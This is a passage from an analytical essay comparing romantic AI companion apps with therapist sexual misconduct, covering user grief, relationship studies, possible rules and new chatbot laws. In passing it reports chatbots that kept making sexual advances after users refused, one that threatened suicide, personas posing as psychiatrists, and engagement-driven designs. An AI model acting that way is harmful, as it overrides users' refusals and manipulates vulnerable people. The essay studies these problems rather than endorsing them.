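On the other reading, people grieved because they had lost something good, and Luka was wrong to take it away. A Norwegian woman in her fifties told Longreads that her Replika, Max, had helped with lifelong social anxiety, depression and panic attacks. In New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams*, a woman who had been sexually and physically abused while growing up said of talking to her companion, "It's like I'm finally getting my voice." If these women are right about the benefit, their distress at losing it would be no more a sign of illness than a widow's grief.

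Grief alone doesn't show which of these readings is right, since people suffer when they lose a good marriage and also when they give up a drug. It would help to follow the same users for a year or more and measure their wellbeing before the change, soon after it and long after it. Users should eventually be better off than when they had the companion if the attachment was harming them, but if it was doing them good, they should stay worse off until they get the companion back or find something as good.

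Researchers could learn more by paying a randomly chosen group of willing users to give up their companions for a month. Allcott and colleagues did this with Facebook in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) and found that people were slightly happier without it. But a month might be too short for someone to get over losing a lover, and the most attached users would probably refuse to take part.

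The existing studies end too soon to show whether users recover. De Freitas and colleagues' Reddit data end before Luka restored erotic role-play, so they cannot show whether its return relieved anyone. Do and colleagues found that distress tended to fade within the two weeks they studied, but this could mean that users were recovering, had left the forum or had found another companion. Many users of Soulmate, an app that closed in 2023, tried to recreate their partners on other platforms.

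Both readings may be partly right. De Freitas told Harvard Gazette that attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself and can make people more resilient, but leaves them exposed to what the company does. That view fits the evidence best. Therapy is different because an affair's value to the client does not excuse the therapist. The woman who chose a lover from a menu was not in treatment, so if the relationship was good for her, that is a reason to let her keep it.

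### When a ban injures the people it is meant to protect

The Italian regulator was worried about children and emotionally fragile people. Luka's response also took partners away from adults worldwide, and the emotionally fragile among them were probably the least able to bear the loss. Do and colleagues listed 30 such changes, 15 of which companies made at least partly for reasons of safety or regulation.

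A person who believes a persona is a psychiatrist might be hurt in a similar way. Deleting the character overnight would end a dangerous deception, but the user would lose what seemed to be a doctor and get no referral to a real one.

Companies should still remove harmful features, just as patients should still come off some drugs that doctors withdraw gradually because a sudden stop is dangerous. How a company ends a relationship seems to matter. When companies offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using an old model for a time, the odds of lonely language ended up about 49% higher, relative to their earlier level, than when companies did offer help. Few companies had offered any, so this figure is also uncertain. Poonsiriwong and colleagues, in *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), propose that companies give users an explicit ending and direct them towards other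 people, much as a psychologist does in the last sessions of therapy.

Delaying a change also causes harm when a chatbot is sending sexual messages to a child or ignoring an adult who says no. A company can stop this behavior immediately and still tell its adult users what is about to change. It can also remove explicit scenes without making the chatbot's tone cold.

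## Effects on later relationships with people

Clients who have had sex with a therapist often find it hard to trust people afterwards, and the women in Luepker's study reported more disruption in their relationships. Critics of companion apps also expect damage to users' relationships, but usually for different reasons. They worry that a chatbot takes up time users would have spent with friends and partners, or that it makes real partners seem disappointing, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

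| Mechanism | How it would work | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned distrust | Someone the person trusted exploits them, so they expect the same from others and avoid closeness | Their trust in people falls afterwards, and falls further than in similar people without the experience |
| Displacement | They give a chatbot time they would have given to people, and their relationships weaken or never begin | Their time with people falls when they start using a chatbot and rises when they stop |
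| Changed expectations | They get used to an artificial partner and judge real ones by that standard | They want different things from partners or sex than they did before |

### Distrust after a therapist's misconduct

Therapy researchers describe learned distrust as the mechanism that affects later relationships. For *The aftermath of therapist-client sex*, Ben-Ari and Somer (2004) interviewed 14 women who had been sexually involved with their therapists. The women said they had been lonely, overwhelmed by problems, and victims of earlier sexual abuse. They discussed whether to sue and how they had changed, including in their relationships with other people. Many had resolved the betrayal in later therapy. For most of them, agreeing to the interview was an important step towards facing what had happened.

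Loneliness and earlier abuse can make relationships difficult, so some of these women might have struggled to trust people even if their therapist had behaved properly. The most distrustful former clients also probably would not have trusted the researchers enough to talk to them. Still, many of the women managed to work with another therapist, which suggests that the distrust need not be permanent.

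Nobody appears to have measured how distrust affects former clients' new relationships, but some research has looked at women who left violent partners. Melin and Salkovskis (2025), in *Sensitivity to betrayal and new intimate relationship building*, gave online questionnaires to 91 survivors and to 42 women who had never had a violent partner. The survivors had all left the violent relationship at least a year earlier. Some were single, and the others were either satisfied or dissatisfied with a new relationship. Higher scores in the table mean a stronger reaction to betrayal.

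| Average score | Single survivors | Dissatisfied survivors | Satisfied survivors | Never had a violent partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of trust | 25 | 27 | 20 | 10 |
| Belief that betrayal changed their life | 32 | 33 | 22 | 12 |
| Preoccupation with betrayal | 37 | 41 | 34 | 16 |

Even the satisfied survivors scored about twice as high as the women who had never had a violent partner, so people can form a good relationship while remaining wary. But the satisfied survivors were more trusting than the dissatisfied ones, and less convinced that betrayal had permanently changed their lives. Melin and Salkovskis point out that distrust may spoil new relationships, or a good relationship may restore trust. They questioned each woman only once, so they could not tell which came first.

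Women who have left a violent partner also have reason to fear physical injury, while many former therapy clients do not. These results therefore make it plausible that a therapist's betrayal would affect a client's later relationships, but they cannot show by how much.

Distrust of therapists does additional damage because it cuts a woman off from the usual source of help, including help with her distrust of men. Her depression or trauma may go untreated and strain her marriage and friendships. If she does return to therapy, she may take a therapist's ordinary mistake, such as forgetting an appointment, for the start of another betrayal. Melin and Salkovskis think that understanding a client's sensitivity to betrayal could help therapists avoid and repair such ruptures.

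### Whether a chatbot can teach distrust of people

People who have been hurt tend to become wary of whatever they think resembles the cause. A client whose psychologist exploited her may come to distrust psychologists, or anyone who takes a close interest in her feelings.

A user who knows that software writes the messages has much less reason to draw conclusions about people. The woman whose Character.AI boyfriend threatened to kill himself became afraid to try another AI relationship. When Luka removed erotic role-play, some Replika users blamed the company and still loved the chatbot. In both cases, the users distrusted chatbots or their makers. That is much less harmful than distrusting people in general, because it is easier to live without a companion app than without friends or doctors.

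A user who believes that a persona is a real psychiatrist could be harmed more than one who knows it is a chatbot. If the persona made sexual advances, this user would think a real psychiatrist had made them and might refuse to see another out of fear. Learning that the psychiatrist never existed might remove that fear, but the user might then feel foolish and be just as reluctant to ask for help.

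Of the three mechanisms, learned distrust has the strongest evidence for therapy but is the least studied for chatbots. No study appears to have measured users' trust in people before and after a chatbot treated them badly.

### Time taken from other people

Whether chatbot use displaces time with other people depends on what the user would otherwise have done. Three hours with a chatbot take no time away from friends if the user would have spent them watching television.

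Some users, though, spend so many hours with chatbots that the time must come from other activities. One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* talked to an AI companion from waking until falling asleep. Kieserman and colleagues found Reddit users whose screen-time records showed more than 19 hours of Character.AI in a day. Some users also said the app interfered with their relationships with family and friends.

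*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the longest study of how much time chatbot users spend with other people. It surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. In both surveys, participants reported how intensively they used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they disclosed to them. In the follow-up, they also reported how much time they spent with other people in person.

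People who used chatbots more intensively at the follow-up spent less time with others, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Both associations were small. A difference of one standard deviation in intensity (roughly the gap between an average user and one in the top sixth) went with 0.17 of a standard deviation less time with people. A standard deviation less time with people in turn went with wellbeing about 0.14 lower. Multiplying the two gives the part of the association between chatbot use and wellbeing that runs through time with people:

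0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations

Zhang and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that reduced contact with people mainly explains why heavier users had lower wellbeing. After they accounted for contact, intensive use was still associated with wellbeing 0.06 lower, three times the difference explained by reduced contact. The remaining association was not statistically significant, but that does not show it is zero.

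The study also can't show that chatbots reduced anyone's time with people, because it measured that time only once. A heavy user who rarely saw friends at the follow-up may have rarely seen them before using a chatbot. The wellbeing questionnaire included questions about loneliness, belonging and social support, so people with fuller social lives would tend to score higher anyway.

About 63% of the original participants did not return for the follow-up, and the most intensive users were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this, but an adjustment cannot show how the missing people would have answered. Also, fewer than 4% of those still using chatbots at the follow-up described theirs as a romantic or intimate partner.

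Randomised trials could show whether chatbot use reduces time with people. In the ChatGPT trial, Fang and colleagues found that participants who spent more time with the chatbot socialised less with family and friends, but this is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant effect of Replika on people's relationships, but ten minutes of use a day is too little to displace much time with others.

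Estimates of how often chatbots replace people vary widely with the research method. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of 1,506 posts from a Reddit community, only 1.1% explicitly described replacing human relationships with an AI companion. In a 2026 survey of young adults with human partners, however, 54% of those who used AI companions said they used them to replace specific human relationships. People seldom volunteer this in a post about something else, while a survey question may prompt them to agree to it. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) acknowledges that its own data, accounts from Reddit users, can't establish whether companions displace human relationships.

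Most of the posts in *My Boyfriend is AI* came from people who were single or did not mention a partner. For single users, the loss might be relationships they never start, which are harder to count than hours with a spouse. Researchers could at least ask some volunteers to give up their companions for a month and record whether they spend that time with people.

### Couples in which one partner uses a chatbot

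The most detailed study of couples is *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026), the survey in which 54% reported replacing human relationships. It covered 2,431 American adults aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married, recruited from commercial survey panels with quotas for sex, region and ethnicity. Willoughby and Carroll work at Brigham Young University, and the two institutes that published the survey aim to strengthen marriage.

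Fifteen percent said they often chatted with an AI romantic companion, and 9% said they also often role-played romantically or sexually. In the main analysis, Willoughby and colleagues treated this 9% as regular users and compared them with everyone else, adjusting for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance.

| Predicted to report a high level of | Regular users | Everyone else | Difference in odds |
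|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 28% | 42% | 46% lower |
| Good communication | 74% | 82% | 40% lower |
| Satisfaction | 57% | 49% | 36% higher |

Willoughby and colleagues describe the first result as a 46% lower likelihood of being in a stable relationship, but 46% is the reduction in the odds. The predicted share with a highly stable relationship falls from 42% to 28%, a drop of about a third, which is still substantial.

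The higher satisfaction came only from satisfaction with physical intimacy. Regular users also reported slightly more sex with their partners than other people did, which is the opposite of what one would expect if chatbots were replacing sex with partners. People with a stronger interest in sex might have more of it with both partners and chatbots. Willoughby and colleagues suggest that the satisfaction may be "fragile", because someone who takes every difficulty to a chatbot avoids hard conversations with their partner. This is possible, but they did not test it.

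According to one heading in the summary, secret soulmates "decrease the stability" of relationships, but a survey taken at one time cannot show this. The text under the heading includes the caveat that the direction of cause is unclear, and Willoughby told Deseret News (2026) the same. People in failing relationships may turn to chatbots for comfort. Regular users also watched more pornography, and the comparison was not adjusted for this, so some of the difference in stability might be due to pornography or to whatever leads people to use both.

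Secrecy is another possible explanation. Among regular users, 30% said their partner knew nothing about the chatbot, and another 25% said their partner knew only part of the truth. About a third of the whole sample considered using an AI companion a form of cheating. A husband who discovers that his wife has hidden months of erotic conversations may feel betrayed, and this could end the marriage even if the chatbot had not taken her time away from him or changed what she wanted from him.

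In an earlier survey by the same group, people in committed relationships were more likely to report using romantic chatbots, according to PsyPost's *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health*. This suggests that chatbots are not only a partner substitute for single people.

### Partners who are always available

Participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* became more invested in their companions because the companions were always available, demanded little effort and spared them the guilt of burdening somebody. A human partner sleeps, has bad days and sometimes needs comforting first. Someone used to a reply within seconds might come to read an hour's silence as neglect, or lose patience with the compromises of living with a person.

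Many users compare people unfavourably with their AI companions. Among the regular users in *Secret Soulmates*, 60% wished their partner behaved more like their AI companion, and 68% wished conversations with their partner were more like those with the AI. (The survey's summary gives lower figures, 50% and 56%, without explanation.) About 62% of the men and 40% of the women wished their partner looked more like the AI. One Character.AI user cited by Kieserman and colleagues expected never to find a partner as perfect as the chatbot.

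These comparisons don't show that the chatbot changed what anyone wanted. A woman whose husband never listens may have wished for better conversations long before she tried an app. The comparison could help her if it leads her to ask him for something reasonable. To detect a change, researchers would need to ask people what they expect of a partner both before they first use a romantic chatbot and afterwards. No study appears to have done this.

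Willoughby and colleagues base their prediction partly on more than two decades of pornography research, which they cite as showing that regular use can create unrealistic expectations about sex and dissatisfaction with a real partner. They think a similar pattern is likely with AI companions, which can also produce explicit material, but their survey did not test this analogy. The analogy is closest for users who treat a chatbot as interactive pornography, and is less relevant to whether users come to expect a partner to always be free to talk.

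### Mafia bosses and possessive boyfriends

Character.AI's most popular romances are often with disagreeable men. Of the popular characters that Kieserman and colleagues analysed, 63% had an intimate relationship with the user. A power imbalance appeared in 26% of the descriptions, violence in 22% and an unhealthy attachment, such as obsessive jealousy, in 18%. All four features were less common in the random sample of characters (51%, 16%, 12% and 9% respectively), so users seem to favour them.

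One popular character shouts at the user and slaps them, and his description presents the two as in love. Another description, from the random sample, invites the user to make an abusive man who hates them fall in love with them. People who play many such scenes, especially teenagers, might come to see jealousy as proof of love or believe that patience will reform a violent partner.

Someone accustomed to these violent characters might put up with too much from real partners, whereas the danger with an undemanding, always-available companion is that users might expect too much. Kieserman and colleagues note that unequal power is also common in popular romantic fiction, and many readers enjoy a domineering hero without wanting a partner like him. A user of Character.AI has more control than a reader, since she can rewrite the scene or leave it. She may learn from this that the scene is only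 a game, or she may come to see the danger as more manageable than it would be with a real man. We can't tell which from the character descriptions, because they contain no information about users' later lives.

### Role-play as rehearsal

Role-play might also improve relationships. Someone who is afraid to admit an attraction or refuse sex could practise with a chatbot, become less afraid, and then do it with a person. Some teenagers have described this, including one who gained the confidence to tell a crush how they felt.

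Some Reddit users in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* used chatbot characters to recover from bad experiences. One replayed situations that had previously set off mental-health episodes, since nobody could get hurt in the role-play, and considered this an important part of recovery. Another bonded with characters who acted as parents and felt healthier as a result. A third, who had never had a loving and caring partner, could experience that kind of relationship with a character. Others explored sexual interests such as bondage.

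In *My Boyfriend is AI*, only 0.1% of the posts, one or two in all, described using AI to practise for relationships. But the posts came from a forum for people with AI partners, where those who practised and moved on are likely to be underrepresented. In *Secret Soulmates*, 68% of the users believed that AI companions enhanced their real relationships. Their partners might not have agreed, and the lower relationship stability among regular users gives some reason to doubt this belief.

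Rehearsal could matter most to people recovering from abuse. If a good relationship restored trust among the satisfied survivors Melin and Salkovskis described, a gentle chatbot might offer a first step. A woman could tell a character to stop and see it stop. If it continued, as Replika did with some users, the exercise could do harm.

A woman who is afraid of men can learn only a limited amount about people from a chatbot, even one that behaves well. Trust usually grows when someone who could hurt us doesn't, but she knows that the character has no body and that she can delete it. She may learn that role-play is safe without becoming any less afraid of men. The practice might still be useful if she has trouble finding the words to refuse.

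A chatbot could also make it easier for a survivor to avoid dating. Melin and Salkovskis cite a long-term study in which most survivors of domestic violence chose to stay single rather than risk another abusive relationship. Having no partner does not in itself mean that a survivor's relationships are impaired, if she is content to be single and enjoys a chatbot's company. It would be a loss if she wanted a partner and the chatbot's comfort kept her from looking for one.

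To tell whether users are rehearsing for relationships with people or avoiding them, researchers would have to track what users later did with other people. They could randomly assign willing adults to practise difficult conversations with a chatbot or to a waiting list, then record whether they had those conversations with people over the following year. Zhang and colleagues followed users for about a year, but few of them had romantic chatbots. No study appears to have followed couples to see which separated, or teenagers into their first adult relationships. A 14-year-old who began role-playing with a Character.AI boyfriend in 2023 is only about 17 now.

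## Which rules for companion apps the comparison supports

Legislators and companies have to decide what companion chatbots may do years before anyone can know how users' later relationships turn out. Psychologists similarly never established how many clients therapist sexual misconduct harms, but they kept the ban, and one defence of it doesn't depend on knowing the exact rate of harm.

### Banning an act that is often harmless

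In *Prior Therapist-Patient Sexual Involvement Among Patients Seen by Psychologists*, Pope and Vetter conceded that their data could lead people to question a total ban, since psychologists who later treated the patients had judged some of them unharmed. Addressing sex that begins after therapy has ended, they argued that a reasonable policy can prohibit an act that "places a third party at risk for ..." even if the act is usually harmless. They gave the example of drunk driving, which should not be allowed just because most drunk drivers get home without hitting anything.

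Pope and Vetter's only stated premise, that the risk is serious, can't justify a ban by itself, because ordinary driving also kills people and no country bans it. The ban on drunk driving is reasonable because it also meets two other conditions: nobody can tell in advance which drunk drivers will crash, so the police cannot stop only those, and the ban is only a small inconvenience to drunk drivers, since they can take a taxi.

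A simple inequality shows how these premises work together. Suppose an activity seriously harms a share *p* of the people who take part, the harm to each is *H*, and each of the others would lose something worth *V* under a ban. If the ban works, it does more good than harm when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *V*

If the harm a ban prevents is 50 times as bad as the loss it causes, the ban is worthwhile when it would protect more than one person in 51. A ban on sex between therapists and clients easily passes this test, because the share of clients harmed may be 60% even if selection bias is strong, and a client who cannot have her therapist can look for a lover elsewhere.

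The phrase "third party" fits therapy less well than it fits drunk driving. A pedestrian never agreed to share the road with a drunk driver, whereas a client may have agreed to the affair. Pope and Vetter's argument therefore depends on the further claim that the therapist is responsible for the risk even if the client agreed to it, which follows from his duties to her. An adult who asks a chatbot for an erotic scene mostly takes the risk herself, so she is more like someone who drinks at home than someone who drives drunk. But she doesn't choose every risk, because the company decides whether the chatbot makes advances she didn't ask for and whether to discontinue it.

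### Testing the argument on adult role-play

Serious harm from romantic chatbots is possible, and some users describe it, but nobody knows how common it is. For therapist sexual misconduct, even cautious assumptions about patients missing from the data give a minimum estimate of four or five hospital stays for every 100 clients involved. The chatbot studies provide no such minimum, and role-play involves no touch and usually no broken professional promise, so there is little reason to assume that it causes harm at a similar rate.

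Predicting who will be hurt is difficult in both cases, but a companion-app company has information that a licensing board lacks. It can see that a user talks to the chatbot for 12 hours a day, has mentioned suicide or has just said no. A rule could apply when these signs appear instead of excluding everyone beforehand. However, no one has shown that the signs predict lasting harm, and a company that scans users' erotic conversations for distress learns even more about their private lives. Because it wants to keep users engaged, it would also have an incentive to decide that a paying customer was fine, much as an infatuated therapist has a reason to think his client is the exception.

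The most disputed premise is how much users would lose under a ban. 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary* reports that in October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had restricted ChatGPT because of mental-health concerns. He acknowledged that this made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He was also announcing erotica for verified adults, so he had a commercial reason to stress this loss. But users with no commercial interest also describe benefits, including sexual exploration without shame and recovery from bad experiences. An erotic novel could replace some of what a ban took from them, but not a chatbot partner that had helped with lifelong anxiety.

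The harm a ban does to users also depends on when it is imposed. A company that decides against erotic role-play before launch disappoints people who were looking forward to it, whereas Luka took away partners that people already had. Some users would also evade a ban by moving to an app with fewer safeguards. If the most dependent users were the most determined to move, the ban would mainly affect the people who least needed its protection.

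Pope and Vetter's argument therefore doesn't support banning sexual role-play for all adults on present evidence. Better studies could change that if they found frequent and lasting harm. The argument is much stronger against a sexual persona that claims to be a therapist. A user who believes the claim could be badly hurt, and banning such personas restricts other adults very little, because they can have the same scene with a character who is not a therapist.

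### One conversation under four rules

Companies could adopt any of four rules for how a model should behave:

- a full ban, under which the chatbot never takes part in sexual role-play;
- a health-persona ban, which applies only to a chatbot presented as a therapist or as health support;
- an ask-and-stop rule, under which the chatbot takes part only if an adult asks and ends the scene as soon as the user refuses;
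- an age-and-disclosure rule, which requires the company to check that users are adults and tell them that they are talking to software, and requires nothing else.

Suppose a woman's husband dies, and she installs a companion app and chooses a friend persona. For six weeks she tells the chatbot about him most evenings. Then one night she writes that nobody else understands her and asks it to be her lover.

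Under a full ban on sexual role-play, the chatbot declines to take part. It might do so kindly and keep talking about her husband, or abruptly change the subject, as Replika's chatbots did in 2023. Either way, she can still confide in it. But the ban does not stop the chatbot from telling her every night that it adores her. She could become just as dependent on it as she would have with the sexual role-play, and just as bereft if the company withdrew the chatbot.

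The effect of the health-persona ban depends on what counts as health support. If she had chosen a character described as a grief counsellor, the chatbot would have to refuse. She chose a friend, so a rule based on the character's label would let the chatbot agree. A rule based on what the chatbot has been doing might forbid it, since the chatbot has spent six weeks helping her with a bereavement. This second rule would protect more people who resemble therapy clients, but it could also deny a romance to anyone who had ever told a chatbot about a bad week.

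A more workable test is whether the character or the company has claimed to offer treatment. Giving the character a clinical title would count as a claim, and so would advertising the chatbot as help for a condition. Under this test, Luka might have had to choose between selling Replika as a way to calm anxiety and selling erotic role-play with it.

The ask-and-stop rule lets the chatbot agree to a scene if the idea was hers. If it had been calling her "darling" for two weeks, she might be responding to its hints, and the company could check its records for them. If she writes during the scene that she feels guilty and wants to stop, the chatbot must drop the role without pleading and go back to being her friend. It can't start another scene the next evening unless she asks again.

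The age-and-disclosure rule would let the chatbot agree to the affair once the company had confirmed the user's age and told her that no human was writing, which she already knew. It would also let the chatbot propose the affair in the first week and continue after she told it to stop.

| Rule | Concerns from therapy that it addresses | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Sexual advances, ignored refusals and the sale of erotic extras | Dependence on an affectionate chatbot, and grief when it goes |
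| Health-persona ban | Betrayal of someone who came for treatment | People who confide in a friend persona, and pressure to buy |
| Ask-and-stop | Consent to each scene, and unrequested advances that lead to a price | Dependence, later loss and effects on human relationships |
| Age and disclosure | Children's consent, and false beliefs about who is writing | Almost everything that could go wrong for an informed adult |

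The comparison with therapy best supports combining the health-persona ban with the ask-and-stop rule. Together they cover users who think they are patients and the many reviewers whose Replika continued after they told it to stop. Neither rule depends on the doubtful claim that lonely adults cannot consent.

A therapist must refuse the widow because he has undertaken to treat her. A psychologist might object that the therapists' ban protects people like her, since she confided for weeks in something that then became her lover. But a human friend who had listened to her for six weeks would be free to say yes, though a decent friend might hesitate. The company can build some of that hesitation into the app. It knows she is grieving, so it should not show her an upgrade offer during that conversation. Before the scene starts, it could also tell her, outside the persona, what is about to change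 and how to reverse it.

### A separate persona or a waiting period

The two-year rule gives a psychologist's influence over a former client time to weaken. It also gives him less reason to court her during treatment, since he would gain nothing for years.

A two-year wait would achieve neither of these for the widow if she kept talking to the chatbot. A psychologist's two years begin when the sessions stop, but she would confide in the chatbot every night of the wait, and by the end it would probably influence her more than before. To copy the professional rule, the company would have to close her account for two years, which would take away the support she came for.

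A wait of a day or a week could also show whether she still wants a lover after a bad night has passed. But she could easily avoid the delay by installing another app in five minutes, and some users might find the wait exciting. A company could test the idea by randomly assigning users who ask for romance to a delay of no time, one day or one week, then asking them three months later whether they were glad they had started.

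A separate persona would offer little protection if it shared the friend's memory. The company could use everything the widow had told the friend, including her husband's name and what she misses about him, to make the lover more persuasive. The separation would still let her leave the lover and keep the friend, whereas a client who becomes sexually involved with her therapist usually can't end that relationship and keep the therapist.

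Separating the memories would make more difference. New York has adopted a strict version of this for children. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars a chatbot from using what a child told it about health or personal matters more than 12 hours earlier, or in any previous session. That rule would be too strict for the widow, because even the friend would forget by the next day that her husband had died. A company could instead keep the friend's record from the lover unless she chose to share parts of it. She might well want to, so that she would not have to explain the funeral to the lover.

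Even complete separation has limits. The same model would probably write both characters, so the lover might sound much like the friend and agree with the user just as readily. The company would still hold the friend's record. Deletion goes further. A California State Assembly analysis of a bill on children's chatbots describes an "ephemeral mode" in which the company permanently deletes a conversation within 48 hours. An adult who chose this mode for her erotic scenes would have much less to fear from a data leak or the sale of the company.

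### What the law requires

California passed its first law on companion chatbots in October 2025. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) requires a company to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human. The company must also have a procedure for preventing suicidal content and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

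The law's only duty about sex is that the company must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit pictures for users it knows to be minors, or directly telling them to engage in sexually explicit conduct. A written erotic scene between a character and a 15-year-old user might not be covered. The law does not restrict sexual role-play with adults.

In September 2026 California replaced the duties to minors. California Legislature's *SB 1119* (2026) removes the provisions that applied only when a company knew a user was a minor. Companies must now either find out users' ages by specified methods or give everyone the protections meant for children. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* describes the new duties, most of which apply from 1 July 2027. A company will have to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot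 from doing any of the following with a child:

- expressing or simulating romantic interest;
- trying to diagnose or treat a health problem, unless it is a regulated product designed for that;
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support;
- claiming to be conscious or to have emotions;
- asking for purchases as though the relationship depended on them.

The default settings will also switch off lasting memory, with some exceptions from age 16, and limit use to two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The rules address nearly every concern that the comparison with therapy raises, including role confusion, exploitation and time taken from other people. They don't address what happens when a companion disappears, and they don't apply to adults unless a company chooses to treat all its users as children.

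New York's general law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. The text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) requires companies to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts. They must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. The penalty is up to $15,000 a day. The law's definition of a human relationship includes intimate and romantic ones, so the legislators knew that people use these apps for such relationships, but they did not restrict that use. The notices correct the false belief that the chatbot is human, but they don't address the attachment of users who already know it isn't.

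Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's stricter law for under-18s on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Besides sexually explicit material and the use of old confidences, it forbids chatbots to state or imply that they have a personal or professional relationship with a child. This rules out psychiatrist and boyfriend personas, and apparently friend personas too. Each violation can cost up to $25,000. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, pointed out that several of the law's terms are broad or undefined, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. She asked where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. Her question is fair, because the bill also bars "emotional appeals" and flattery.

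Other states have passed laws about therapy instead of companionship. Since August 2025, Illinois has allowed only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work, but it may not make therapeutic decisions on its own. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada forbids companies to program an AI system to provide professional mental-health care or to claim that one can. Tennessee passed a law in 2026 against advertising or presenting an AI system as a qualified mental-health professional. Pennsylvania has relied on its older medical-licensing law in the suit over Emilie.

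These laws resemble the health-persona ban but go further, because they cover a chatbot posing as a therapist whether or not it turns sexual. They address the betrayal of people who think they are in treatment. They largely don't cover a companion that never claims to treat anybody, even if it has listened to a widow for six weeks. Illinois also exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, and a company might argue that its companion qualifies.

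In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million over Replika. It found that the company had lacked a proper legal basis for processing users' data, had not explained the processing clearly and had no working age checks. Children's access and the handling of users' disclosures both matter for erotic conversations, but the fine did not address the chatbot's advances or the adults who lost their chatbot partners after the regulator's 2023 order.

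None of these laws requires a chatbot to stop when an adult says no. General consumer law may fill part of the gap. In October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. But deception is hard to show when the user knows she is talking to software and complains only that it would not stop.

### What developers allow

Altman promised that OpenAI would permit erotica in December 2025, but the company postponed it. A spokesperson said at the time that OpenAI still believed in "treating adults like adults", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. In March 2026 OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that staff worried about unhealthy attachments and about minors seeing sexual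 material, while investors saw a small return for the risk. According to TechSpot, OpenAI wanted to concentrate on other products. In September 2026 the project had no launch date and the existing limits on erotic content still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

ChatGPT's current policy is therefore close to a full ban on erotica, though for several different reasons, which could change. OpenAI's rules for teenagers go further. According to 24tv.ua's *ChatGPT для подростков уже запущен, но у экспертов есть серьезные сомнения*, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or hint that it has feelings. Child-safety groups welcomed parts of this but wanted independent tests, because OpenAI had not published error rates for the system that estimates users' ages.

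OpenAI also says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it intends to optimise ChatGPT's answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time spent chatting that does the user no good. This policy addresses exploitation more directly than a ban on erotica does, since a chatbot can keep people talking without any sex. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the company follows it.

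Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibits erotic chats altogether. xAI is far more permissive, and TechSpot describes its chatbot Grok as known for a "Spicy mode" and looser limits. xAI's acceptable-use policy has banned sexual material involving children and pornographic likenesses of real people, but not erotic role-play between an adult and a fictional character. That is close to the age-and-disclosure rule. Reporters found that Ani, Grok's animated girlfriend, had an affection score that rose as users talked to her and unlocked lingerie once it was high enough. Even the ask-and-stop rule might allow this design, because an adult who plays along has agreed to it, although the design makes sexual attention a reward for continuing to chat.

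Replika and Character.AI, which bans explicit sex and restricts under-18s, fall between these companies.

OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding about its adult mode. It has enough users to run the missing trial by offering the mode to a randomly chosen half of the verified adults who ask for it and comparing the wellbeing and relationships of both halves after a year.
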